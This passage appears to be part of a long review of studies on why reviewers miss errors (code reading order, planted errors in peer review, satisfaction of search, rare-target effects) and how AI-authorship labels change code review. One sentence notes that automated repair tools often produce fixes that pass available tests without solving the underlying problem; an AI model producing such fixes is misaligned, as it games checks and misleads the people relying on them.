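In the 2012 study, the mathematicians' extra eye movements were mostly between neighbouring lines, which is where they would find the first fault in Proof 4. But a long proof may introduce a condition on page 3 and violate it on page 40. Someone who reads in order and doesn't turn back has to compare the later step with what they remember. None of these studies measured how often readers catch such errors, but the distance should make them harder to catch than a bad step between adjacent lines.

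### Reading code in the order it runs

Programs contain many connections between distant lines, because a computer does not simply run a program from top to bottom. Busjahn, Bednarik and colleagues, in *Eye Movements in Code Reading* (2015), illustrate this with a four-line program:

```
1  n = 3
2  while (n > 1):
3      print n
4      n = n - 1
```

The lines appear in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 but run in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 2, 3, 4, 2, because the computer returns to line 2 after each pass and stops when n reaches 1. If line 4 added 1 instead of subtracting it, the program would never stop. Line 4 would still look normal on its own, so a reviewer would have to compare it with the condition in line 2 to see the problem.

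Busjahn and colleagues tracked the eyes of 14 beginners taking a Java course and six professional programmers. About 80% of the beginners' eye movements went forward when they read English prose, compared with 70% when they read code. When the professionals read code, 60% of their eye movements went forward. They looked directly at 41% of the words and symbols in the code, compared with 52% for the beginners.

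The researchers then scored how closely each person's gaze followed the two orders, with higher scores for closer matches. They used an algorithm that biologists developed to compare protein sequences. It aligns the sequence of lines a person looked at with the model sequence, adding 3 points for each match and subtracting 3 for each mismatch, 2 for each extra look, and 1 for each step the reader left out. Because people read a program more than once, the researchers allowed the model sequence to repeat.

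| | Text order | Execution order |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners | −12.8 | 8.7 |
| Professionals | −113.6 | −46.5 |

Both groups' eye movements were closer to the execution order, and the difference was larger for the professionals. The scores can't be compared between the groups, because the professionals mostly read more complex programs, whose execution order jumped around more. The programs could therefore partly explain the professionals' less orderly reading.

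Peitek, Siegmund and Apel, in *What Drives the Reading Order of Programmers?* (2020), removed this problem by giving the same ten programs to 12 beginners and 19 programmers with intermediate experience. They also measured how far each program's layout departed from the order in which it runs. For every method, which is a named block of code, they counted the lines between its call and the start of its definition. They then divided the sum of these distances by the average length of a method. One of their programs has two methods, of seven and four lines, and a single call from line 11 to line 2. The distance is 9 and the average length is 5.5, so the score is about 1.6, which is fairly low.

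More experienced programmers followed the order of the text less closely, as Busjahn and colleagues had found, but the program's layout affected reading order more than experience did. Where an author puts a function therefore affects the order in which a reviewer reads the code. In the programs Peitek and colleagues used, which had no more than 30 lines, following a call meant looking up or down the screen. In a large AI-written program, it may mean opening another file, and a reviewer may be tempted to trust the function's name instead.

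Participants in both studies had to summarise a program, work out its result or answer a question about it. Neither study asked them to find errors, so the experiments don't show that people who follow the execution order catch more bugs. Following it still seems a sensible way to find a loop that never stops.

### Checking a design against its requirements

To know whether a program is the one the customer asked for, a programmer has to compare it with a second document, even after tracing every step. Uwano, Monden and Matsumoto, in *DRESREM 2*, tracked the eyes of reviewers as they compared documents for a system that searches rental houses. The reviewers had a 40-line statement of requirements, a 30-line design document, a sample data file and a general checklist. They could see only one at a time and switched between them using tabs.

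The researchers had planted nine defects in the design: three functions that did not meet the requirements, three requirements that the design left out, and three additions that nobody had asked for. Most of these defects would be very hard to identify from the design alone, because a page can look complete without a required search option, and an option nobody requested can look like a useful feature.

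The study included 11 graduate students and one faculty member, but the researchers discarded one person's data because the eye tracking was inaccurate. The remaining 11 reviewers took an average of 25 minutes and found an average of 5.45 of the nine defects. They switched between documents every 19.9 seconds on average, or about 75 times per review.

| Document | Average share of viewing time | Range |
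|---|---|---|
| Design | 68.0% | 54.8–73.3% |
| Requirements | 28.5% | 19.8–40.9% |
| Checklist | 2.2% | 0–3.6% |
| Data file | 0.6% | 0–1.2% |

Reviewers who spent more of their time on the requirements tended to find more of the omissions, with a correlation of 0.59. The researchers call this significant, but the p-value was 0.054, just above the usual limit of 0.05. With only 11 reviewers and three omissions to find, one or two people could have changed the result. The researchers report no such correlation for the other two kinds of defect, so their broader conclusion that people who concentrated on the requirements found more defects goes beyond their figures.

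The result for omissions is still plausible, because a reviewer can notice that something is missing only if they know it should be there. People who review AI-written code may have to take their requirements from the prompt, which can be much vaguer than the document in this study. If the prompt omits a requirement, comparing the code with the prompt will not reveal that the code omits it too.

The number of switches is also a rough indication of effort. These reviewers went back and forth about three times a minute even though the requirements and design totaled only 70 lines. A design of several hundred pages would require many more comparisons, and reviewers would have to find the matching passage before making each one. It is unknown how often they would skip a comparison.

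### Errors planted in papers sent for peer review

In a scientific paper, the method has to suit the question, the analysis has to suit the data, and the conclusion has to follow from the results. Several medical journals have tested their reviewers by planting errors in a manuscript and counting how many the reviewers reported.

For *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues wrote a fictitious paper about a trial of the drug propranolol for migraine and planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it. They sent it to 262 reviewers for an emergency medicine journal and received 203 reviews. For *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers and asking them to sign their reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted. Their main aim was to test whether anonymity affected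 the quality of reviews.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ, some of whom received training. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later critique of peer review, the trial used three papers with nine major and five minor errors, and between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper.

| Study | Major errors planted | Average number reported | Share reported |
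|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 | 3.4 | 34% |
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues | 9 per paper | 2.6–3.0 | 29–33% |

Reviewers in all three studies reported at most about a third of the major errors. In the study by Baxt and colleagues, the 117 reviewers who recommended rejecting the paper found 39% of the major errors, while the 15 who recommended accepting it found 17%.

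These figures cover different kinds of error. A reviewer who knows enough about trials can recognise some errors from a single passage, such as a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. Others show only when the reviewer compares separate parts of the paper. In the clearest example, Baxt and colleagues found that 68% of reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the paper's conclusions.

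Reviewers may have noticed more errors than they reported. A reviewer who has found two fatal flaws has enough reason to reject a paper and may not list the rest. The averages also leave out false alarms, so they don't measure how well reviewers could tell sound methods from faulty ones.

None of these researchers tracked the reviewers' eyes, so the studies show how much reviewers failed to report but not why. A reviewer who missed the unsupported conclusion might have skipped the results, read them without understanding the statistics, or understood them and never compared them with the conclusion. Eye tracking could identify the reviewers who skipped the results. To separate the other two groups, researchers would also need to ask reviewers what the results meant.

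## Length, tiredness, rare errors and the decision to stop looking

Reviewers can seldom know when they have made enough comparisons, so they have to decide when to stop. A sensible rule is to stop when another minute of looking seems too unlikely to reveal an error to be worth the time. Few reviewers work this out explicitly, but the rule helps explain why they miss more errors in long material, late in a session, after finding one error, and when errors are rare.

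### How the expected error rate affects when to stop

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 files, some of which contain one error each. If a file is faulty, the reviewer has a 20% chance of finding the error in each minute of reading. The reviewer moves on when the chance of finding an error in the next minute falls below 1%.

If 100 of the files are faulty, a reviewer who spends four minutes on each file will find about 59 of them. The other 41 are among the 941 files that still look clean, so each of those 941 has a 4.4% chance of being faulty. Another minute on each would reveal an error in only 0.9% of them, so the reviewer stops. If a share p of the files is faulty, the chance that a file is faulty after n minutes without finding an error is p × 0.8ⁿ / (p × 0.8ⁿ + 1 − p).

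| Faulty files per 1,000 | Minutes before giving up on a file | Share of errors missed | Faulty files approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 14 | 4% | 22 |
| 200 | 7 | 21% | 42 |
| 100 | 4 | 41% | 41 |
| 40 | 0 | 100% | 40 |

In this example, cutting the number of faulty files from 200 to 40 barely changes how many of them the reviewer approves, because the reviewer checks less as errors become rarer. Real reviewers are less mechanical, and someone checking the software for a pacemaker should continue well past the 1% point. Tiredness and a queue of waiting work also move the stopping point, because a tired reviewer is less likely to find an error in each minute, and each minute spent checking delays the work in the queue.

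### The order of the files

Code review tools usually list changed files alphabetically, and most developers start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether a file's place in the list affects how well people review it. They first analyzed 219,476 pull requests (sets of proposed changes) from 138 popular Java projects. Files near the top drew more comments than files further down, even after the researchers accounted for the number of lines changed, the number of commenters and whether the file contained tests.

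Comments are a rough measure of how carefully someone reviewed the code, because a reviewer might mention a repeated problem only once, in the first file where it appears. However, the researchers found such comments in just eight of the 100 pull requests they checked by hand.

The researchers then ran an experiment in which 106 people, most of them software developers, reviewed a code change with five files of 44 to 63 lines each. They planted one defect in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for about half of the participants. They did not tell the participants that the code contained defects.

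One defect was in a function that sets discounts. According to its documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get 10% off, but the code tests for `membershipLevel > 2`, so customers at level 2 get no discount. The other was a missing `break`, the instruction that ends one case in a list of alternatives. Without it, the program applies the UK shipping rate and then continues into the next case, which doubles the cost.

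| Defect | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The odds of finding the wrong discount were 64% lower when it was in the last file. For the missing `break`, the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers revealed the defects afterwards and asked about their position, 73% of participants said it had not affected whether they found the wrong discount, and 76% said the same of the missing `break`.

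Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the wrong discount took more mental effort to find than the missing `break`. To find the wrong discount, a reviewer has to compare the code with its documentation, whereas someone used to checking for `break` can spot its absence without understanding the rest of the function. One participant who missed the discount error said "there was not anything obviously wrong with the code". If this explanation is right, detection will drop most at the end of a long review for errors that show only in a comparison. The experiment is weak evidence for it, because the missing `break` showed a smaller difference in the same direction, and the gap between the two effects is small enough to be due to chance.

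Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1 minutes. They may have been tired, keen to finish, or faster because they understood the change better by then. Without eye tracking, the researchers could not tell whether participants who missed the discount error had read the line containing it.

### How long a careful review takes

The two files with defects were about 45 lines long, so these times work out to roughly 315 lines an hour in the first file and 440 in the last. At those speeds, one person would need between 1,130 and 1,590 hours to review a program of 500,000 lines, or 280 to 400 working days at four hours of careful review a day. Sumner's conversion of a program of about that size took 11 days.

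The estimate may be somewhat high, because two short files can be on screen at once. It is also based on the pace participants chose, which was too fast to be safe, since about half of them missed each defect.

Reviewers also seem to become less productive during a single sitting. O'Reilly's *A Developer Does a Little Code Review*, an extract from a book on the evidence about software development, uses data that Dunsmore published in 2000 to plot the average number of defects reviewers had found over time. For about the first hour, they found another defect every ten minutes. After 60 to 90 minutes, the rate dropped sharply.

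The extract treats this as fatigue, but the reviewers may have already found most of the defects they were capable of finding. Giving them new code of the same difficulty after an hour would help separate the two explanations. Tired reviewers would still do badly on it, while reviewers who had only run out of easy defects would start finding defects faster again.

If an hour is the useful limit for one sitting, reviewing 500,000 lines would take more than 1,100 sittings. Shorter sittings would not help a reviewer compare distant parts, since they could read two contradictory passages months apart.

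Psychologists have long studied a similar decline in vigilance tasks, in which people watch a display for rare signals. Their attention drifts, and a signal can appear and vanish before they notice it. Code stays on the page, so a reviewer whose mind has wandered can go back and reread it. The decline could therefore be smaller in code review, if reviewers notice that their attention has lapsed.

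Evidence on radiologists is tentative. AuntMinnieEurope's *radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions* describes a study in which performance dropped late, but the researchers could not tell whether readers were losing vigilance or adapting to the test set. If vigilance was the cause, they expected a larger drop in hospitals, where disease is rarer than in a test set. A drop caused by adapting to the test would not carry over to hospitals.

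### Missing a second error after finding a first

Radiologists are more likely to miss an abnormality if they have already found another one in the same image. Researchers call this satisfaction of search, because in the 1960s they assumed that a reader who had found something felt satisfied and stopped looking. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* cites an estimate that these misses account for up to a third of errors in some kinds of radiological reading.

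In 1990, Kevin Berbaum and colleagues introduced a method for testing this that later studies followed. They took chest X-rays showing a real abnormality and made copies with a simulated nodule added. Radiologists read both versions and rated their confidence in what they reported. They were worse at detecting the original abnormality when the nodule was present, even though the abnormality was equally visible in both versions.

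Early studies gave little support to the idea that readers stopped too soon. In 1991, Berbaum's group found that radiologists spent as long on images with an extra nodule as on those without one. In 1998, the group used eye tracking and found that radiologists also looked at the original abnormality for as long when the nodule was present as when it was absent. An eye-tracking study by Samuel and colleagues found that readers had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed, and that recognition errors rose by 20% when an image contained more than one abnormality.

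Researchers therefore proposed two other causes. One is that a reader who has found one kind of abnormality starts looking for more of the same kind. In a simulated luggage search, people missed fewer second items when they resembled the first. The other is that keeping the first find in mind uses up attention and memory. When researchers removed the first target from the display as soon as people found it, they became better at finding the next.

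Total viewing time can hide early stopping, however, because examining and reporting the first find also takes time. *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later study of chest CT scans by Berbaum's group. The readers, most of them still in training, spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained an added nodule and 12 seconds less on the rest of the scan.

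Hollingworth and colleagues designed an experiment to measure search time separately. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests, some easy to see and some faint, and asked people to find every face. Every picture with two faces had matching versions with only one of those faces. The researchers tested 60 people with no radiological training and 18 radiologists, and told them to average no more than 30 seconds per picture.

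| | Untrained people | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Found the faint face when it was alone | 58% | 69% |
| Found the faint face when there was also an obvious one | 48% | 50% |
| Time before giving up after missing a lone faint face | 16.5 s | 31.9 s |
| Time before giving up after finding only the obvious face | 12.8 s | 21.2 s |

The search times for untrained people exclude the seconds they spent reporting a face. A programming error prevented the same correction for radiologists, who probably searched for closer to 17.5 seconds, in fact, after finding an obvious face. Untrained people who kept searching longer after finding an obvious face also tended to find more of the faint ones, with a correlation of 0.54.

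Part of the fall in detection could have been a statistical artefact. If researchers count only the pictures in which someone found the obvious face first, they leave out those in which the faint face was unusually easy to see and was found first. After correcting for this, Hollingworth and colleagues expected untrained people to find 55% of the faint faces, but the participants found 46%. Radiologists found 47%, compared with an expected 66%.

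Stopping early may even have been reasonable. Each untrained participant saw 36 pictures with an obvious face and 24 without one, and 12 pictures in each group contained a faint face. The chance of a faint face was therefore one in three when there was an obvious face and one in two when there wasn't. Participants didn't know these proportions but could have learned them as they went along. Stopping early would be harmful when checking code if one bug is a sign of others, for example because the author misunderstood the task.

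Experiments on code review have not found satisfaction of search so far. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, 26 people found both defects, and about 25 would be expected to if finding one had no effect on finding the other. They also describe an earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues, in which reviewers who saw a comment about one bug were no more likely to overlook other kinds. Both experiments used small changes, so they don't rule out the effect in reviews that last for hours.

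### Missing errors because they are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 in a laboratory search task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that participants missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Some laboratory misses are slips by people who have fallen into the habit of answering "absent", but the effect remains when researchers remove those slips.

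In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether the same thing happens to specialists doing their real jobs. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service. They added the cases slowly enough that the share with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each added case went to one of the service's 14 radiologists. Later, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a session of about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

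| | Cases with cancer | Cancers missed | Healthy cases reported as abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal hospital work | about 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Test session | 50% | 12% | 27% |

The difference in missed cancers was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. Radiologists missed 15 cancers in their normal work. In the test session, all six readers found seven of those, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so all 15 could be seen.

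The two sets of readings differed in setting as well as rarity, because the radiologists did one in a hospital and the other in an experiment. Interruptions during normal work could account for some of the misses. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains them, because the radiologists believed the hospital cases came from real patients. Making the test cases truly rare in a laboratory would have required thousands of healthy mammograms.

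Jeremy Wolfe told WBUR (2011) that the researchers had deliberately included many difficult cases, so the 30% is also not the hospital's usual miss rate. Comparing the two settings is more informative than either figure alone.

Rarity seems to matter for each kind of target separately. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for forbidden items in luggage. Of the 78 forbidden items, 30 each appeared in fewer than 0.15% of searches. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found those items only 27% of the time, but found items that appeared in more than 1% of searches 92% of the time. Players also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which could explain part of the gap.

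A reviewer of AI-written code could face the same problem even if errors were common. Someone who finds a poorly named variable in every file would still expect errors, but might no longer be watching for a missing security check that turns up once in a thousand files.

### Stopping early or needing more evidence

Rarity could make errors easier to miss in two ways. A reviewer might stop looking sooner and never reach the error. Or they might look at everything as before but raise their decision threshold, so that they need stronger evidence to report a problem.

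The total number of misses can't show whether reviewers looked at fewer errors or reported fewer of the ones they looked at. In an invented example, a program contains 100 errors. When the reviewer expects errors to be common, they look at 90 of them and report 90% of those. The other two rows show what happens if rarity changes only one of these figures.

| | Errors looked at | Share of those reported | Errors found | Missed without looking | Missed after looking |
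|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors seem common | 90 | 90% | 81 | 10 | 9 |
| Reviewer stops earlier | 70 | 90% | 63 | 30 | 7 |
| Reviewer needs more evidence | 90 | 70% | 63 | 10 | 27 |

Whether the reviewer stops earlier or needs more evidence to flag a line, 37 errors remain in the program. False alarms don't distinguish the two changes, since a reviewer who reads less code will also flag fewer sound lines. Eye tracking would distinguish them, because stopping earlier adds search errors, while needing more evidence adds mostly decision errors.

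In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) varied how often targets appeared. When targets became rarer, people needed more evidence to report one and gave up sooner when they found nothing. Their ability to tell targets from other items, measured by d′, did not change. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that rarity affects two separate criteria, one for judging each item and one for ending the search.

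*Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking work in which most misses came from incomplete searches, and attributes them to a low threshold for quitting. But people also miss rare targets when they can't quit. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) had people monitor a moving display continuously, with no separate searches to end. They attribute the higher miss rate for rare targets in this task to a change in how strongly an item has to stand out before it gets attention.

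*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on the decision threshold. It combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which about half of the searches contained a target with one in which at most 30% did. When targets were rare, people's thresholds were an average of 1.8 standard deviations higher, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not reliably differ from novices.

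The true shift may be smaller. The larger studies in the analysis found smaller shifts, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished. The researchers also had to leave out more than half of the eligible comparisons because the publications did not report enough data.

The mammogram results suggest that a higher threshold explains only part of the rise in misses in the hospital. Calculated from the published rates, d′ is about 1.8 in the test session and 1.4 in normal work. If only the threshold had changed, misses would have risen from 12% to about 17% as false alarms fell from 27% to 20%. The remaining 13 percentage points of the rise would need another cause, such as shorter searches or the distractions of a working hospital. This calculation is rough because the hospital false-alarm rate comes from single readings of 50 mammograms.

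### When rarity made little difference

Several studies of radiologists found no prevalence effect. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues gave 22 experienced radiologists the same 30 chest X-rays, 15 of which showed nodules. Depending on the group and the reading, they told the radiologists to expect 9, 15 or 22 nodules, or gave no number. According to Health Imaging's *Radiology*, the radiologists' overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

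Even the lowest of those numbers is far from rare. Reed and colleagues also measured accuracy by the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms at every possible threshold. A radiologist who becomes more reluctant to report a nodule moves along that curve without changing the area under it, so this result is compatible with a higher threshold. Evans and colleagues describe a similar case, in which David Gur's group found in 2003 that rarity did not change the area under the curve. When the group reanalysed the data in 2008, it found that readers' confidence ratings had shifted as would be expected with a higher threshold.

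*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found that neither experts nor novices missed more of the rarer abnormalities. This result is harder to dismiss because the study counted misses directly. However, the paper suggests that the task may have been too easy, since participants made few errors of any kind.

In the analysis by Caruso and colleagues, the threshold also rose more in experiments that told people after every search whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. The prevalence effect disappeared in some experiments without feedback, and it reversed in certain sorting tasks, where people began to count more borderline items as targets.

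Code reviewers seldom learn straight away whether they were right to approve a file, so laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the problem for them. But they do get delayed feedback. If a program runs for months without trouble, its reviewers may conclude that there was little to find. It is not known whether this raises their threshold in the same way.

### What happens as AI errors become rarer

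If the prevalence effect carries over to AI output, reviewers will be more likely to miss each remaining error as AI systems improve, but the total number of missed errors could still fall. Suppose reviewers miss 12% of errors when half of 1,000 files are faulty and 30% when 1% are, as the radiologists did with cancers. They would approve 60 faulty files in the first case and three in the second. The invented reviewer at the start of this section approved about 40 faulty files whether 200 or 40 of the 1,000 were faulty. This happened because that reviewer spent less time on each file as errors became rarer and eventually stopped opening files, which the radiologists could not do.

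Human review would add much less protection when errors are rare, though. In this example, reviewers would read the same number of files but remove only seven faulty ones, compared with 440 when errors were common. The errors in the three faulty files reviewers would miss could also be more serious than average, if AI systems learn to avoid simple mistakes first.

There is little direct evidence from people checking AI output. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, who planted errors in patient messages drafted by AI. The physicians who reviewed the messages caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, and were about as likely to catch an omission as a false statement. The study doesn't show whether they would have missed more if errors had been rarer. To find out, researchers would have to give different groups the same faulty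 messages among different numbers of sound ones.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a similar experiment with an AI reviewer. A Claude model checked AI-written financial summaries and could look up the original figures one line at a time. It looked up more figures when the researchers told it that the drafts had a higher error rate. This isn't direct evidence about people, but it shows that an AI reviewer's effort can also depend on how many errors it expects. Replacing a human reviewer with an AI might therefore not remove the problem.

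Planting known errors among real ones can make reviewers expect more errors. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that a version of this reduced misses in a laboratory search. Adding reviewers may help less. If two people each miss 30% of errors independently, 9% will get past both. But people who see the same low rate of targets tend to develop the same bias, according to *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a field experiment on people who label rare events. Two reviewers who both expect clean code would then miss many of the same errors, and the share that got past both could be much closer to 30%.

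## How reviewers read code labelled as machine-written

If reviewers look harder when they expect errors, telling them that an AI wrote the code might make them more careful. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 14 people faulty code from the AI tool GitHub Copilot without saying where it came from, and 11 of them did not realise that an AI had written it. Several experiments have tested how provenance labels, which tell reviewers who or what produced the code, change the way people read it, but few measured whether the labels help people find bugs.

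### Human-written code with a false AI label

The 32 practitioners in the experiment by Khojah and colleagues came from 20 organisations and had an average of seven years' experience. They reviewed four Python files based on popular open-source projects. The project versions predated Copilot and ChatGPT, so people had written all the code. The researchers labelled some segments as written by CodeForgeAI, a chatbot they had invented. They told participants to imagine a company that let employees use this chatbot if they labelled its code.

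Two of each person's four files contained one or two labelled segments. The researchers rotated the labels so that some people saw a segment with a label and others saw the same segment without one. Differences in the code therefore can't explain the results.

Reviewers looked longer at code labelled as machine-written, with an estimated increase in fixation time of about 39% (95% credible interval 9% to 75%). The effect varied among the seven segments. Reviewers spent about 5 seconds longer on a six-line segment that otherwise took 15 seconds, and about 15 seconds longer, a 60% increase, on a 25-line segment. The label made little difference on very short or simple segments. The 60% figure is the largest of seven uncertain estimates, so it may overstate the effect for that segment.

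Complexity seemed to matter more than length. The label had more effect on how reviewers read the six-line segment, which had nested conditions, than on how they read a five-line function that followed the same pattern as its neighbours. One game developer said that a person who wrote strangely complex code probably had a reason for it, but that such code from an AI "immediately jumps out at me".

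Besides naming the author, the label highlighted the segment in colour and gave the date and the prompt, the instruction the chatbot had supposedly received. Colour attracts the eye, and comparing a prompt with the code requires looking at the code more. Researchers could find out how much of the extra time was due to the mention of AI by putting a human author's name and task description in the same highlighted format.

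### Whether saccade length measures thoroughness

Khojah and colleagues reasoned that people make longer eye movements, or saccades, when they skim and skip material than when they read line by line. The label made almost no difference to the length of saccades within a segment, with an estimated increase of 1% and an interval from 7% shorter to 11% longer. The researchers concluded that people had reviewed labelled code for longer but no more thoroughly.

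Saccade length can help distinguish reading from skimming, but it is a poor measure of thoroughness. If one reviewer reads a function once and another reads it three times in the same way, their saccades have the same average length, although the second has checked it more thoroughly. Careful checking can also involve long saccades, for example when a reviewer compares a variable's starting value with a condition 20 lines below.

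Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, interpret the same measure differently. They expected reviewers who distrusted a piece of code to search it in a less organised way, with shorter saccades, which would make short saccades a sign of inefficiency. The result from Khojah and colleagues suggests that the label did not get skimmers to read every line, but it doesn't show that reviewers wasted the extra time.

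The researchers planted faults in every file, using valid code that did the wrong thing, but did not score whether anyone noticed them. It is therefore unclear whether people used the extra seconds to find more bugs or spent them rereading faulty lines and accepting them. The researchers also said they would not assess participants' performance, which may have made people less careful than they would be at work.

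### Using the prompt as a specification

Fourteen of the 32 participants said they had used the prompt in their review. Five treated it as a requirement the code had to meet, seven as documentation that explained the code, and two as both. Those who treated it as a requirement looked back and forth between the prompt and the code, while those who treated it as documentation usually read it first and returned to it less often.

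A prompt can help a reviewer tell whether the code or its description is wrong. In one labelled function, the code converted Celsius to kelvin, but the description inside the function gave the conversion as Celsius to Fahrenheit. The prompt was for a formula to convert Celsius to kelvin, so the description was probably wrong and the code right. When the prompt and the code disagree, the reviewer may still have to ask the author which is correct, as one participant did.

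Reviewers who treat the prompt as documentation may miss more faults than those who compare each part of it with the code. Proofreaders miss more misspellings in words they can predict, and a reviewer who has just read what a function should do may likewise see the function they expect. This is an inference from research on reading, and Khojah and colleagues did not test which group found more faults.

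Real prompts may also be harder to use than the ones in this experiment, which were a sentence or so long and accompanied a few lines of code. Programmers often reach a result through a long exchange with an AI, changing their request along the way. Khojah and colleagues recommend storing the whole conversation outside the code, where reviewers can open it when needed. Finding the current requirement in it could take a lot of work.

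### What reviewers said and what they did

Twenty participants said they had reviewed labelled and unlabelled code the same way, but they tended to glance at the prompt or the labelled segments. The other 12 said they had looked for different things in the two. Those who trusted AI more expected it to get the logic right and concentrated on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. The researchers found no consistent gaze pattern that distinguished the two groups of 20 and 12.

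A test manager who trusted AI code more than human code said they paid little attention to code labelled as machine-written unless they had time to spare, but their recording showed them spending longer on the labelled segments. This evidence comes from only one person.

Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. Khojah and colleagues see a gap between this claim and the unchanged saccades. But "more thoroughly" can mean "for longer", and participants did look at labelled code for longer. Their companies had given them little concrete guidance on reviewing AI-generated code, so they had to decide for themselves what being careful meant.

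### Earlier experiments with machine labels

Bertram and colleagues asked ten students to accept or reject six bug fixes in a large Java program. For each student, they attributed three fixes to a human programmer and three to an automated repair tool, regardless of who or what had written them. The students had up to ten minutes per fix and could look through the whole program.

The label made no significant difference to how long the students took, how accurate they were or how many fixes they accepted, but it did seem to change where they looked. They spent more time on the code when it was labelled as human-written, and more time on the tests when it was labelled as the tool's. Focusing on the tests would be sensible, because automated repair tools often produce fixes that pass the available tests without solving the underlying problem. The students also rated the code labelled as human-written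 as more readable, so they may have turned to the tests because they expected the machine's code to be hard to follow.

The evidence for this shift is weak. The researchers report F(1, 5) = 2.149 with p < 0.05, but that F value corresponds to a p-value of about 0.2. Either the paper contains a reporting error or the result was not significant. Khojah and colleagues could not have found the same shift, because they gave their participants no tests.

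Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, recorded 37 students' brain activity and eye movements while they reviewed 60 short code changes. Before each change, the students saw a picture of its supposed author, either a man, a woman or a computer, although people had written all the changes.

| Supposed author | Changes accepted | Average response time |
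|---|---|---|
| Woman | 84.4% | 20.8 s |
| Man | 79.7% | 21.7 s |
| Machine | 78.0% | 21.7 s |

Huang and colleagues report a bias against machines, but the students accepted changes from the machine almost as often as changes from men. Chance could easily explain the gap of 1.7 percentage points. The higher acceptance rate for changes from women is more distinctive.

The supposed author had no significant effect on overall gaze measures among the 24 students with usable recordings. Each change stayed on screen for only 25 seconds, so reviewers had little opportunity to spend longer on code labelled as machine-written. The brain-imaging analysis compared how male and female reviewers responded to code by men and women, so it is not evidence about machine labels.

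Only four students said they would consider whether a machine had written the code. Yet when the researchers asked all the students to compare the two kinds of code, they received 23 comments that the machine's was worse and eight that it was better.

### When people also had to fix the code

Tang and colleagues provide the best evidence that knowing the origin of code can improve results. They asked 28 people, most of them students, to find and fix 12 bugs in Java code that Copilot had written. They told half of the participants in advance that Copilot had written it. Participants had 20 minutes for each of three tasks and could run the code and ask Copilot for help.

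| | Told | Not told | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 58% | 45% | 0.04 |
| Fixation time | 254 s | 207 s | 0.05 |
| Self-rated effort | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.04 |
| Uses of code-tracing tools | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.08 |
| Uses of Copilot | 11.2 | 6.1 | 0.09 |

Participants who knew the code's origin fixed about seven of the 12 bugs on average, compared with a little over five for the others. They also reported working harder and looked at the material for longer, in line with the result from Khojah and colleagues.

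Closer reading may not explain the whole improvement. People who knew about Copilot seem to have used it more, so the AI may have helped them fix bugs they would otherwise have found but not fixed. With only 14 people in each group, chance differences in skill could also explain some of the gap.

Tang and colleagues also conclude that the informed group paid more attention to the prompts, which appeared as comments in the code. Their figures suggest the opposite, since this group spent more time on code relative to comments than the other group did.

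### Urgency and the author's rank

Reviewers may also respond to information unrelated to AI. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes an eye-tracking study in which every participant looked at the author's picture on a proposed code change, but only 2% said they had.

Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye for Trust*, asked 37 students to review six fixes to the Java program that Bertram and colleagues had used. They varied each fix's apparent priority (high or low) and its apparent author (a senior developer earning $100 an hour or a junior one earning $40).

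| | High priority | Low priority | Senior author | Junior author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review time | 449 s | 406 s | 429 s | 420 s |
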